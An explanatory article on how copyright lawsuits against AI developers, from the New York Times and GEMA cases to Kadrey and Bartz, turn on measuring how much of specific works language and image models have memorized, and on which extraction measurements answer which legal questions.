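# How lawsuits shape the science of measuring training data memorization

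## What memorization means and why copyright cases turn on it

A machine learning model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of it from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have memorized some of their training texts, including news articles, song lyrics and parts of books, and image generators have memorized some pictures. Most of what a model learns from its training data is more general, such as grammar, facts, and the usual structure of a sonnet or a legal brief. Copyright owners and AI companies are now fighting in court over how much models have memorized and how easily they reproduce it.

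The best-known of these disputes began on December 27, 2023, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's GPT models had memorized its articles. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints one of the newspaper's exhibits. Given part of a *Times* investigation into New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 continued it almost word for word for several paragraphs. It shortened "signature yellow cabs" to "yellow cabs" and, in the description of what the Taxi and Limousine Commission oversees, replaced "cabs" with "medallions", the permits that cab owners need. It also skipped a few lines about Mayor Bill de Blasio and the $855 million that the city had made from medallions. Apart from that gap, the match is what researchers call near-verbatim, meaning the same as the original except for small differences such as punctuation or a few words.

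### How a passage gets into the weights

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fifty tokens come to about 37 English words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, the model uses its weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer sequence. A full answer takes hundreds of these steps.

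Suppose a prompt from the taxi article ends with "the city agency that oversees", and the model gives "cabs" a probability of 0.6, "medallions" 0.3, and everything else 0.1 (these figures are invented). On average, six runs in ten would produce the newspaper's wording, "cabs", and three would produce GPT-4's, "medallions". The same prompt can therefore yield a perfect copy on one attempt and a flawed one on the next. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts this at the centre of the legal problem. A database stores a document that a user can look up, whereas weights store statistical relationships that make some outputs more likely than others.

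At each position in a training text, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If an article occurs only once among billions of documents, its effect is small, and adjustments from the other documents soon override most of it. The model mostly retains patterns that many texts share. But if the article occurs hundreds of times, because other sites reposted it or quoted it at length, the same adjustments are repeated hundreds of times, and the probability of each next token in its exact wording can rise close to one.

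Small gains at each token matter a great deal because they multiply. The probability that a model continues a prompt with one particular passage of *n* tokens is

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of the next correct token, given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. Consider 50 tokens, a common unit in extraction studies. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is already a good guess, the whole passage comes out about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 0.9 per token it comes out about once in 200. At 0.99 the odds are better than even, roughly 60%. Ordinary skill at English gets a model to high probabilities on the easy tokens (after "kill the golden", nearly any model will favour "goose"), but seldom on every token of a long and distinctive passage.

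### One passage, memorized, extracted and regurgitated

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definition of memorization for lawyers. Under it, a model has memorized a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. This excludes paraphrases, which are not near-exact, and stock phrases, which are not a substantial portion. The copy must also be of that specific piece, so a model that can write a convincing news story about taxis has not necessarily memorized one. The definition does not require anyone to have obtained the copy, which is covered by two other terms. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorized training data, and regurgitation means the model outputting such data, whatever the user intended.

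Suppose a company has just finished training a model on data that included many copies of the taxi article, and the weights now give the article's wording a very high probability. The model has already memorized the article, even though nobody has typed a prompt yet, because memorization happens during training. If the company adds a filter that compares every answer with a database of news stories and blocks the matches, users may never see the article, but it will still be in the weights.

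Next, a lawyer for the newspaper gets access to the model without the filter. She pastes in the article's first paragraph, asks for more, and receives the second, third and fourth. This is extraction, because she deliberately sought the text and got it. It is also regurgitation, a term that covers both deliberate and accidental cases. Later the company releases the model with a filter that misses some matches. A student who has never heard of the article asks why so many New York cab drivers went bankrupt, and the model answers with the newspaper's paragraphs. This is regurgitation but not extraction, because the student wasn't looking for the text. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the filter and the user's purpose changed.

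OpenAI responded publicly to the *Times* in January 2024. It suggested that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts, and said this misuse was neither typical nor allowed. The economist Tyler Cowen went further, joking that the newspaper might as well sue a toothpick maker, since a precise enough measurement of a toothpick gives a number that can be converted into the text of today's lead story.

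The toothpick joke fails because a person can read an article off a toothpick only by putting the whole article into the instructions for measuring and translating. The newspaper's prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model supplied hundreds of further words that were not in them. OpenAI's point about frequency is stronger. An exhibit chosen from many attempts can prove that an article is in the weights, but it is poor evidence of what ordinary readers receive. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a developer can block many outputs with refusals and filters, but they add that the developer also chose the training data and procedure, which affect how much the model memorizes.

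### Copies, similarity and fair use

US copyright law gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the right to make copies. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which the work is fixed and from which a person can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. An AI company may make copies at more than one point. It copies works when it assembles its training data, and Lemley and Cooper note that the companies concede this and defend it as fair use. If the model memorizes a work, the weights may be another copy, and each output that shows the text to a user may be one more.

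US courts have not yet decided whether the weights can be a copy. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, and an English court held the opposite the same year about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cooper and Grimmelmann think that a model is a copy, in the statute's sense, of whatever it has memorized, though they take no position on whether that copy infringes. In his later article with Lemley, Cooper predicts something narrower: American judges will probably find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work. (Lemley has in the past represented defendants in several of these suits, including cases against Meta and Anthropic.)

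To prove infringement, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the protected part of it. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, so any newspaper may report that more than 950 cab drivers filed for bankruptcy, but the *Times* owns its sentences about them. Courts have therefore been skeptical of broad claims about model output. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the books in its training data. A year later, a New York judge let the *Times* proceed with its claim that OpenAI's models had produced text substantially similar to its articles.

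A defendant that did copy can still win on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Act. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not merely repeat the original;
- the nature of the original work, with more protection for a poem than for a directory;
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
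- the effect on the market for the original.

Memorization bears on most of these factors. A company will argue that its model analyzed millions of books to learn how language works, but that argument is harder to sustain if the model reproduces their text. Reproduction may hurt the company's case most on the fourth factor, because a reader who can get a chapter from a chatbot may not pay for it. Lawyers call this market substitution. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the critical question in the pending cases as whether models help people create new expression or substitute for the works in their training data by making protected expression available.

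Two California judges ruled in 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *Kadrey*, Lemley and Cooper report, the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had not brought enough evidence of harm to their market, so a better record might have changed the result.

### How a lawsuit produces a measurement

Authors and publishers often bring class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. A judge must first agree that the members' claims have enough in common. Memorization can make this harder to show, because a model may have memorized most of one author's novel and none of another's. The number of works infringed also affects damages. A US plaintiff who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

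Discovery comes next, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. This can be the only way for an outside tester to get access to a company's training data, its logs of user conversations, or the model underneath a production system. The production system is the version sold to users, with its safety training, filters and other tools. Each side then hires experts, who run tests and describe their methods and results in written reports, which the other side's experts challenge. Either party may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge can grant it when the material facts are not in real dispute.

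In a case about an older kind of AI, a comparison of texts led to partial summary judgment. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for legal research. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos and drew many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes in its Westlaw service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed significantly from the court opinions they summarized. The trial judge reviewed these and granted summary judgment on 2,243 of them, finding the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Without the comparison with the opinions, ROSS could have said that both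 texts merely followed the same public source.

### The research began with privacy

The scientists who first measured memorization in large language models were studying privacy, not copyright. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) explains that he and his colleagues had in mind cases like a hospital that trains a model on patient records and then releases it. An attacker might query the model and recover a patient's medical history.

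Their 2020 study used GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT with 1.5 billion weights. The team let the model generate text without a meaningful prompt, picked out strings it had likely memorized, and searched the internet for them by hand. They checked 1,800 candidates and found about 600 that the model had memorized. Carlini called the chance that GPT-2 had produced those strings by luck "astronomically low". The team stopped at 1,800 because the checking was slow, so 600 is far from a full count of what GPT-2 had memorized. The result also doesn't mean that a third of the model's output was copied, because the team checked only likely hits.

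The 2022 follow-up set out to measure what makes memorization grow. It found three influences:

- **Model size.** Larger models memorized much more of the same training data. The researchers also tested models that had trained on other data, and these did not improve on the same passages as they grew. A big model's general skill at English therefore could not explain the trend.
- **Repetition.** The more often a sequence occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to memorize it. Some sequences seemed to need very few repeats, but the study counted only exact ones, and a sequence that occurred once might have had a million near-twins.
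- **Prompt length.** A prompt with 500 words of the original context recovered far more than one with 50. A test that uses short prompts will therefore miss text that the model holds.

The first finding comes from comparing models trained in the same way. Carlini points out that each new generation will not necessarily memorize more, because developers may find ways to make smaller models equally useful.

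Both studies aimed to establish undeniable lower bounds on memorization. To persuade a hospital not to train on its records, a researcher needs verified leaks, and a hundred are almost as persuasive as a thousand. So the team prompted the models adversarially to find the worst case, and looked for data such as email addresses and phone numbers. Carlini says bluntly that an attacker has no use for a leaked poem. Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have cited these studies, although the courts are interested in works like poems, and often in what happens in ordinary use, which the experiments did not measure.

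### The cases in late 2026

*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 139 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by August 31, 2026, including settled ones such as the authors' class action against Anthropic. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, reported that eight more followed in November.

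Only one appeals court has ruled on whether AI training can be fair use. On September 29 the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' victory over ROSS, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appellate decision on the question. The judges relied on the fact that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose. The decision does not address regurgitation, because ROSS's search engine generated no text and returned only passages from judicial opinions.

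The largest pending decision is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who has the *Times* case together with a dozen or so others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked for summary judgment in September, and on November 6 the judge admitted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and the US government has sided with OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation took a middle position. It considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. This distinction also matters to anyone who tests chatbots for memorization, because text copied from a page the chatbot has just fetched is not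 evidence of memorization.

A fair use motion is also pending in Massachusetts, in the record labels' 2024 suit against the music generator Suno over about 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that at the end of October, Suno asked to pause a newer suit over more than 60,000 recordings until that motion is decided. In January, Cleary Gottlieb expected motions during 2026 that could decide the cases against Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA.

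The music publishers' case against Anthropic in California deals most directly with memorized text. In March the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear. A ruling on November 4 dismissed a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs but did not settle this dispute. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint in the dismissed suit.

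The judge has heard long arguments about the 499 songs but does not appear to have reached a decision, based on reports through mid-November. At a hearing on October 21, she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". Her main concern, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, was that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output the case was about.

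## Which measurement answers which legal question

Judge Lee had trouble finding out which outputs the Anthropic case was about, and that problem is common. A copyright suit over an AI model can raise at least five questions, and each requires a different measurement. Lemley and Cooper cite an estimate that a model with 6 billion weights had memorized about 1% of its training data. That figure is useful to an engineer, but a novelist can't learn from it whether her own book is in the 1%, whether any reader has received a page of it, or even whether the developer trained on it.

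| Legal question | Quantity that answers it | Tempting but unsuitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a copy of the work? | How much effort it takes to extract that one work | The average share of training data memorized |
| Does an output infringe? | Similarity between that output and the protected parts of the work | The probability that the model produces it |
| Is the use fair? | Length, completeness, cost and frequency of the copies | The most striking single exhibit |
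| Can authors sue as a class? | How much memorization varies between their works | The result for one famous book |
| Did the developer train on the work? | The developer's data records | A failed attempt at extraction |

### Is the model a copy? Munich and London

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. Some of the tests used custom assistants whose settings described them as experts able to recite all lyrics in full, according to the Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). The chatbot ran no web search, so it could not have fetched the words from a website. Its answers were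 altered versions of the songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

The judges inferred from these answers that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics. They ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex, as PwC's *LG München Urteil GEMA gegen Open AI* recounts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) describes a further finding that the probabilities of memorized tokens are often close to 100%, so a model keeps returning the same words even when a program picks tokens partly at random. The model's ability to reproduce the songs was enough for the judges, who did not ask anyone to locate the lyrics among the weights.

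This evidence suits the question well because a prompt with little more than a song's title supplies almost none of the lyrics, so nearly every matching word must come from the model.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court relied on technical evidence that the weights do not directly hold the pixels of the training images and that any one image changes them only slightly. The judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

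Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that Getty got the model to produce its trademark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. A watermark is also weak evidence that a model memorized any particular photograph, because it appears on so many pictures that a model can learn it as a general feature of agency photos.

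The London court's account of training is right for a typical image but not for every image. Haviv and colleagues note that researchers have used carefully designed prompts to extract near-copies of specific photographs from diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. The two rulings therefore conflict less on the facts than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges had nine works and matching outputs, whereas the London judge had mainly a general description of what weights are.

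The Munich court returned to the subject on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno over six pieces of music. GEMA's testers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. LG München I (2026) lists how many times they entered the same prompt for each song: 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for the others. These counts are not failure rates, because by GEMA's own account other attempts also produced infringing music, and it picked the most striking result for each song.

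PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges found Suno's model had memorized the compositions. But GEMA lost one of its other claims because of the 176 prompts. German law gives authors a right over making a work available to the public at a time of the user's choosing, and someone who may need 176 attempts can't choose the time. The number of attempts mattered for the claim about access to the song, but it did not prevent the court from finding that the model contained it.

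None of these rulings is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that Suno is considering an appeal. In August 2026, PPC Land found no appellate ruling in Germany or England on whether model weights can contain a work.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

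No US court has decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works they contain. The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training says they can, because the weights are fixed in a storage medium and so anything they contain is fixed too. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this. They use a five-step argument to predict that US courts will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward.

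1. The statute's definition of a copy requires storage that lasts more than a moment, but the stored form need not look like the work. Weights could therefore qualify.
2. The mere ability to produce a work is not storage. Microsoft Word has every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but a user gets the play out only by typing it in.
3. The difference between Word and a stored file lies in what a person must put in to get the work out. A file name is enough to open a compressed song or photograph, and lawyers treat that file as a copy even though compression has removed some detail.
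4. Models fall at different points between these extremes, depending on the work. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, generated all 304 pages with a 99.2% match. The same procedure recovered nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on it.
5. The statute does not settle where in this range a copy begins. Its definition of "fixed" even requires the author's authority, so on a literal reading no infringing copy could exist. Courts will have to reason from logic and purpose, and easy extraction is good evidence that the work is in the model and did not come out by chance.

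The weak point is the move from the last step to the conclusion, where ease of extraction goes from being evidence of a copy to being the definition of one. Lemley and Cooper insist that a memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it. Under their legal test, though, a model could begin to contain a copy when someone publishes a better extraction method, even if its weights haven't changed. They accept that the answer will depend on the state of the research and call this result unsatisfying. They would prefer a rule based only on what the model outputs.

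Whether a model's weights contain copies of works matters because a copy can infringe even if nobody ever sees it. If they do, every download of an open-weight model would make another copy of each work inside it, and a plaintiff could ask the court to order the model's destruction. According to Lemley and Cooper, a developer might still avoid liability if a court treated a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to count, or found the copy in the weights to be fair use.

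### The case for separating memorization from copyright

Haviv and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars in Israel, think that existing extraction tests cannot establish that a model is a copy. A program can open a PDF without any advance knowledge of the document. An extraction test, they argue, is more like an attempt to recover a deleted file, because the investigator contributes prior knowledge, special techniques and persistence. In one of Cooper and Lemley's experiments, the testers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting the model with other passages from the book. Containing a work's information is not enough to make something a copy either. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains everything in the original, yet it is arguably not a copy.

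They also point to the user's role. US courts have generally required a deliberate act of copying before holding someone directly liable. When a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its equipment, the court held that the subscribers had made the copies because they had pressed the button. By the same reasoning, a model may not itself be an infringing copy, even if a determined user could make one from the data it holds.

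Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether training put it into the weights. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program trained on natural images fills in what the signal lacks. But in extraction, the model under test generates the passage itself, without such a program. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic to a rule based on outputs but doubt that it is current US law, because courts have refused to limit copyright to copies that communicate something to an audience.

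The reply succeeds for *Harry Potter*. Haviv and colleagues ask for a test as neutral as a PDF reader, and a standard decoding program that starts from a few opening words comes close, since it contains no information about the remaining 300 pages. Their objection gets stronger as the prompts get longer and the attempts more numerous, as two harder cases show.

Suppose a model completes a prompt with a particular 50-token passage once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once, and needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%. The model has almost certainly memorized the passage, since Lemley and Cooper report probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶ for comparable books published after a model's training.

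They think a court would probably find no copy in the model if the passage emerges only by luck among thousands of different outputs, whether or not it counts as memorized. The other outputs were not stored in the weights, so it is hard to argue that the matching one was. In this case, the model stores something closer to a set of ingredients than to a copy.

But the same probability can describe a passage that is easy to retrieve. A probability of 1 in 1,000, spread evenly over 50 tokens, is about 87% per token, so the correct token is by far the most likely at every step. Each rival passage might have a probability of only 1 in 100 million. Anyone who has the weights can run beam search, which looks for the most probable passage overall instead of drawing tokens at random. It will often return the memorized text on the first try. Lemley and Cooper would group such a work with *Harry Potter*.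 To apply their test, a court must therefore know how the program chose its tokens and how likely the alternatives were, as well as the 1 in 1,000 figure.

On Haviv and colleagues' view, the choice of procedure makes no difference, because the test has not shown that the model is a copy, and the one matching output infringes only if it contains enough protected expression. The Munich court might well disagree, because it found memorization in Suno's model after as many as 176 prompts for one song.

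**Some passages appear only when the tester supplies most of the text.** A model might produce the last 20 words of a 200-word poem perfectly every time, but only after the tester has typed in the first 180. The tester has supplied 90% of the poem, so the result doesn't show that the model contains the whole poem, much as typing *Hamlet* into Word doesn't show that Word contains the play. At most, it shows that the model contains a copy of the last 20 words, and not even that if a reader could have guessed them, as with a refrain.

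The Munich court found infringement in an output that reproduced only 15 words of a lyric. Haviv and colleagues would still resist calling the model a copy, because the result depends heavily on what text the tester already had. Under either approach, a fair score counts only words that were not in the prompt.

The Munich judges made a similar distinction when they decided who was responsible for ChatGPT's outputs. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that a developer can lose control over an output to a user who provokes it, but that simply asking for a song's lyrics is not provocation.

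### Does an output infringe?

A judge or jury decides whether a model's output is too similar to the original by comparing the two texts. Once a user has received the output, the probability that the model would generate it does not affect that comparison. In October 2025, Judge Stein compared ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels with the originals after OpenAI asked him to dismiss a group of authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books.

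The plaintiffs filed examples, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, the judge applied the "more discerning observer" test, which ignores stock characters, abstract ideas and other unprotected material and compares what remains. He concluded that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the original's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes".

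The judge had earlier rejected a similar claim about summaries of *New York Times* articles. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, those summaries repeated unprotected elements such as facts and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The October ruling only allowed the authors' claim to proceed, and the judge expressed no view on fair use.

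The judge read the outputs and compared them with the books, without relying on any technical measurement. A standard extraction test would have missed the problem, because a summary can retell a whole plot without sharing any run of 50 tokens with the novel.

The right measure of similarity depends on the kind of work. Haviv and colleagues distinguish thin from thick protection. A news article that mostly conveys facts has thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying, so a test for long matching passages suits it. A novel has thick protection, which extends to its developed characters and the structure of its story. Protection can extend to characters in images too. Haviv and colleagues show recognizable pictures of Super Mario that, to their knowledge, match nothing in the training data. Such pictures could infringe even if the model has not memorized any particular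 picture.

Tests for matching text can also overcount. Models often memorize the copyright notice at the front of a book, because publishers print nearly the same notice in many books. Lemley and Cooper note that memorizing this notice would not be infringement.

In the Suno case, the judges refused Suno's request for expert evidence and compared the music themselves. According to PPC Land, they examined bass figures, upbeats and intervals. In one passage, Suno's version had a minor sixth where the original had a major sixth, and the judges decided that such changes did not stop listeners from recognizing the song.

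Plaintiffs can't avoid this comparison by proving that a developer trained on their work. In *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, the plaintiffs claimed that a music model's outputs were derivative works simply because the developer had trained it on their recordings. A New York judge dismissed that claim in May 2026.

### Is the use fair?

Four quantities matter most: the length of the copied passages, the share of the work they cover, what it costs a user to get them, and how often users do. Some of these can favor the plaintiff while others favor the developer. Suppose a tester recovers 90% of a $12 novel from a chatbot but spends $100 on queries. The amount copied weighs against the developer, but no reader would spend $100 to avoid paying $12, so few sales are at risk. A song lyric that appears after one free question is much shorter, but it is a far better substitute for the original.

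In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. Haviv and colleagues observe that the authors who sued, like the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, did not produce sufficient evidence of infringing outputs. The judge treated the training as transformative partly for this reason. The ruling therefore does not show that Claude's weights held none of the books, and another plaintiff could bring the missing evidence. The judge also held that downloading pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling on training.

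The Munich court applied the American four-factor fair use test to Suno's training because Suno had trained its model in the United States. The court rejected fair use and distinguished both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because GEMA had shown recognizable copies in the outputs. On market harm, it noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024. It reasoned that with so many users, the effect would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a similar song.

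That calculation leaves out a term. The number of copies that users receive is

copies = prompts × share of prompts that ask for the song × share of those that yield a copy.

The figure of 1 in 176 belongs to the last term, because it comes from prompts that already contained the song's original lyrics and title. Most visitors to a music generator presumably ask for something else. If one visitor in 10,000 (an invented rate) had entered the lyrics of "Atemlos" once during the month, that would make 221 prompts and, at 1 in 176, about one copy. GEMA argued that users regularly enter original lyrics and cited forum and social media posts, which show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

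Memorization would matter less under a theory the Copyright Office put forward in its 2025 report. The Office argues that AI outputs can dilute the market for human works by competing with them, even when they copy nothing. If courts agree, a songwriter could show harm from a flood of new AI-generated songs, and measuring copied text would reveal little about that harm. Lemley and Cooper consider the theory contrary to existing case law.

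They think memorized text that stays in the weights may be fair use for much the same reasons as the training was. But the developer's case is weaker in one respect, because it sells access to the model but not to the training dataset.

### Can authors sue as a class?

For a class action, the useful measurement is how much extraction varies from work to work, which an average doesn't show. Suppose testers can extract an average of 1% of the text of 100 novels. They may have found a few pages of each novel, in which case the authors have similar claims. Or they may have found the whole of one novel and nothing of the other 99, in which case one author has a strong claim about the model and the rest have almost none.

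The evidence so far suggests that memorization varies widely from book to book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* and none of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was a named plaintiff against Meta. Lemley and Cooper add that results also differ between model families, versions and sizes, so a class action covering several models would have to account for that variation too. If a court adopted their functional test, it would have to decide separately for each book whether the model is a copy.

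Testing every book takes a lot of computing time. Cooper and his colleagues used more than a year of graphics-processor time to test Meta's Llama models on roughly 0.1% of Books3, a collection of about 200,000 pirated books. At that rate, the whole collection would take over a thousand processor-years, and Books3 was only a small part of the training data. With a random sample, researchers could estimate what share of the books a model has memorized in much less computing time, but they could not identify whose books those are. A court would need to know that before deciding who had a claim.

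Authors have an easier time when they challenge something the developer did to all their books alike. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* concerned pirated copies, and whether Anthropic downloaded a book does not depend on how much of it Claude has memorized. Judge Stein let the authors' case proceed on the Martin summaries, but those examples do not show that ChatGPT's summaries of other authors' books are equally close to the originals, and his ruling leaves that harder problem for later. GEMA avoided the problem in Munich by suing over short lists of named songs.

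### Did the developer train on the work?

The best evidence of whether a work was in the training data is data provenance, the record of what a developer trained on and where it came from. A failed extraction is weak evidence that a work was absent, as *Sandman Slim* shows. A successful extraction is more informative, but the judges in the Munich case against OpenAI didn't need one to establish that the lyrics were in the training data, because both sides accepted that they were. The judges needed the outputs only as evidence that the model had retained the lyrics.

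Records can also be used to establish facts that no test of the weights could, such as how a company obtained its training data. Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloads. The Munich court held that Suno therefore lacked lawful access, one of the court's two reasons for refusing to apply the German exception for text and data mining. According to PPC Land, the court also put the burden on Suno to show where it had obtained each work and whether the source had restricted the work's use.

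## How to measure what a model's weights hold of one book

A developer's records can show that it trained a model on a novel, but not how much of the novel the model retained. With an open-weight model, anyone with the book's text and enough computing power can measure that directly. Before the copyright suits, though, researchers mostly wanted one memorization figure for the whole model.

### Why an average says little about one book

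To get that figure, researchers draw thousands of passages, typically 100 tokens each, at random from the training data. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage and generate 50 more, always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding). A passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the original exactly. The extraction rate is the share of passages extracted.

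These rates are usually small. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) drew three samples of 40,000 passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Even with a more sensitive test than greedy decoding, the highest rate among 13 models was about 0.6%, for Llama 3.1 70B. Defendants often cite such low rates when they call memorization a rare "bug".

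If the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 were each 300 pages long, a rate of 0.6% could mean either that the model had memorized about 1,200 of them from cover to cover or that it had memorized just under two pages of each.

In a July 2025 talk, *What Copyright Can Learn from Memorization Measurements of Language Models*, Cooper told machine learning researchers that their standard methods don't fit copyright litigation well, because it is about specific works. His team began with *The Great Gatsby*, then used the complaint in *Kadrey v. Meta* to find the plaintiffs' books and tested those.

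### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding's second weakness is that it gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model. Each of the first 36 tokens of the target was the model's most probable next token. The 37th was the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token, the text drifted away from the original, and the test recorded a failure. With the correct 37th token in place, every later token of the target was again the most probable. If a program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as most chatbots do, the model produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

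Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a user would see a passage. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, because no other token can be more likely. But a user whose program samples tokens according to their probabilities will see the passage only about once in 200 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, whereas 9.04% had some chance of appearing if a user tried often enough. But when they counted only passages with at least an even chance of appearing, the rate stayed below the greedy one until they allowed more than 17 attempts. The choice of test also changed which of two similar-sized models appeared to have memorized more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo was more likely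 to reproduce the emails at every number of attempts.

Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures the extraction probability *q*, the chance that the model, given the first half of a passage, outputs exactly the second half in one attempt. It is the product of the model's probabilities for each token in the second half.

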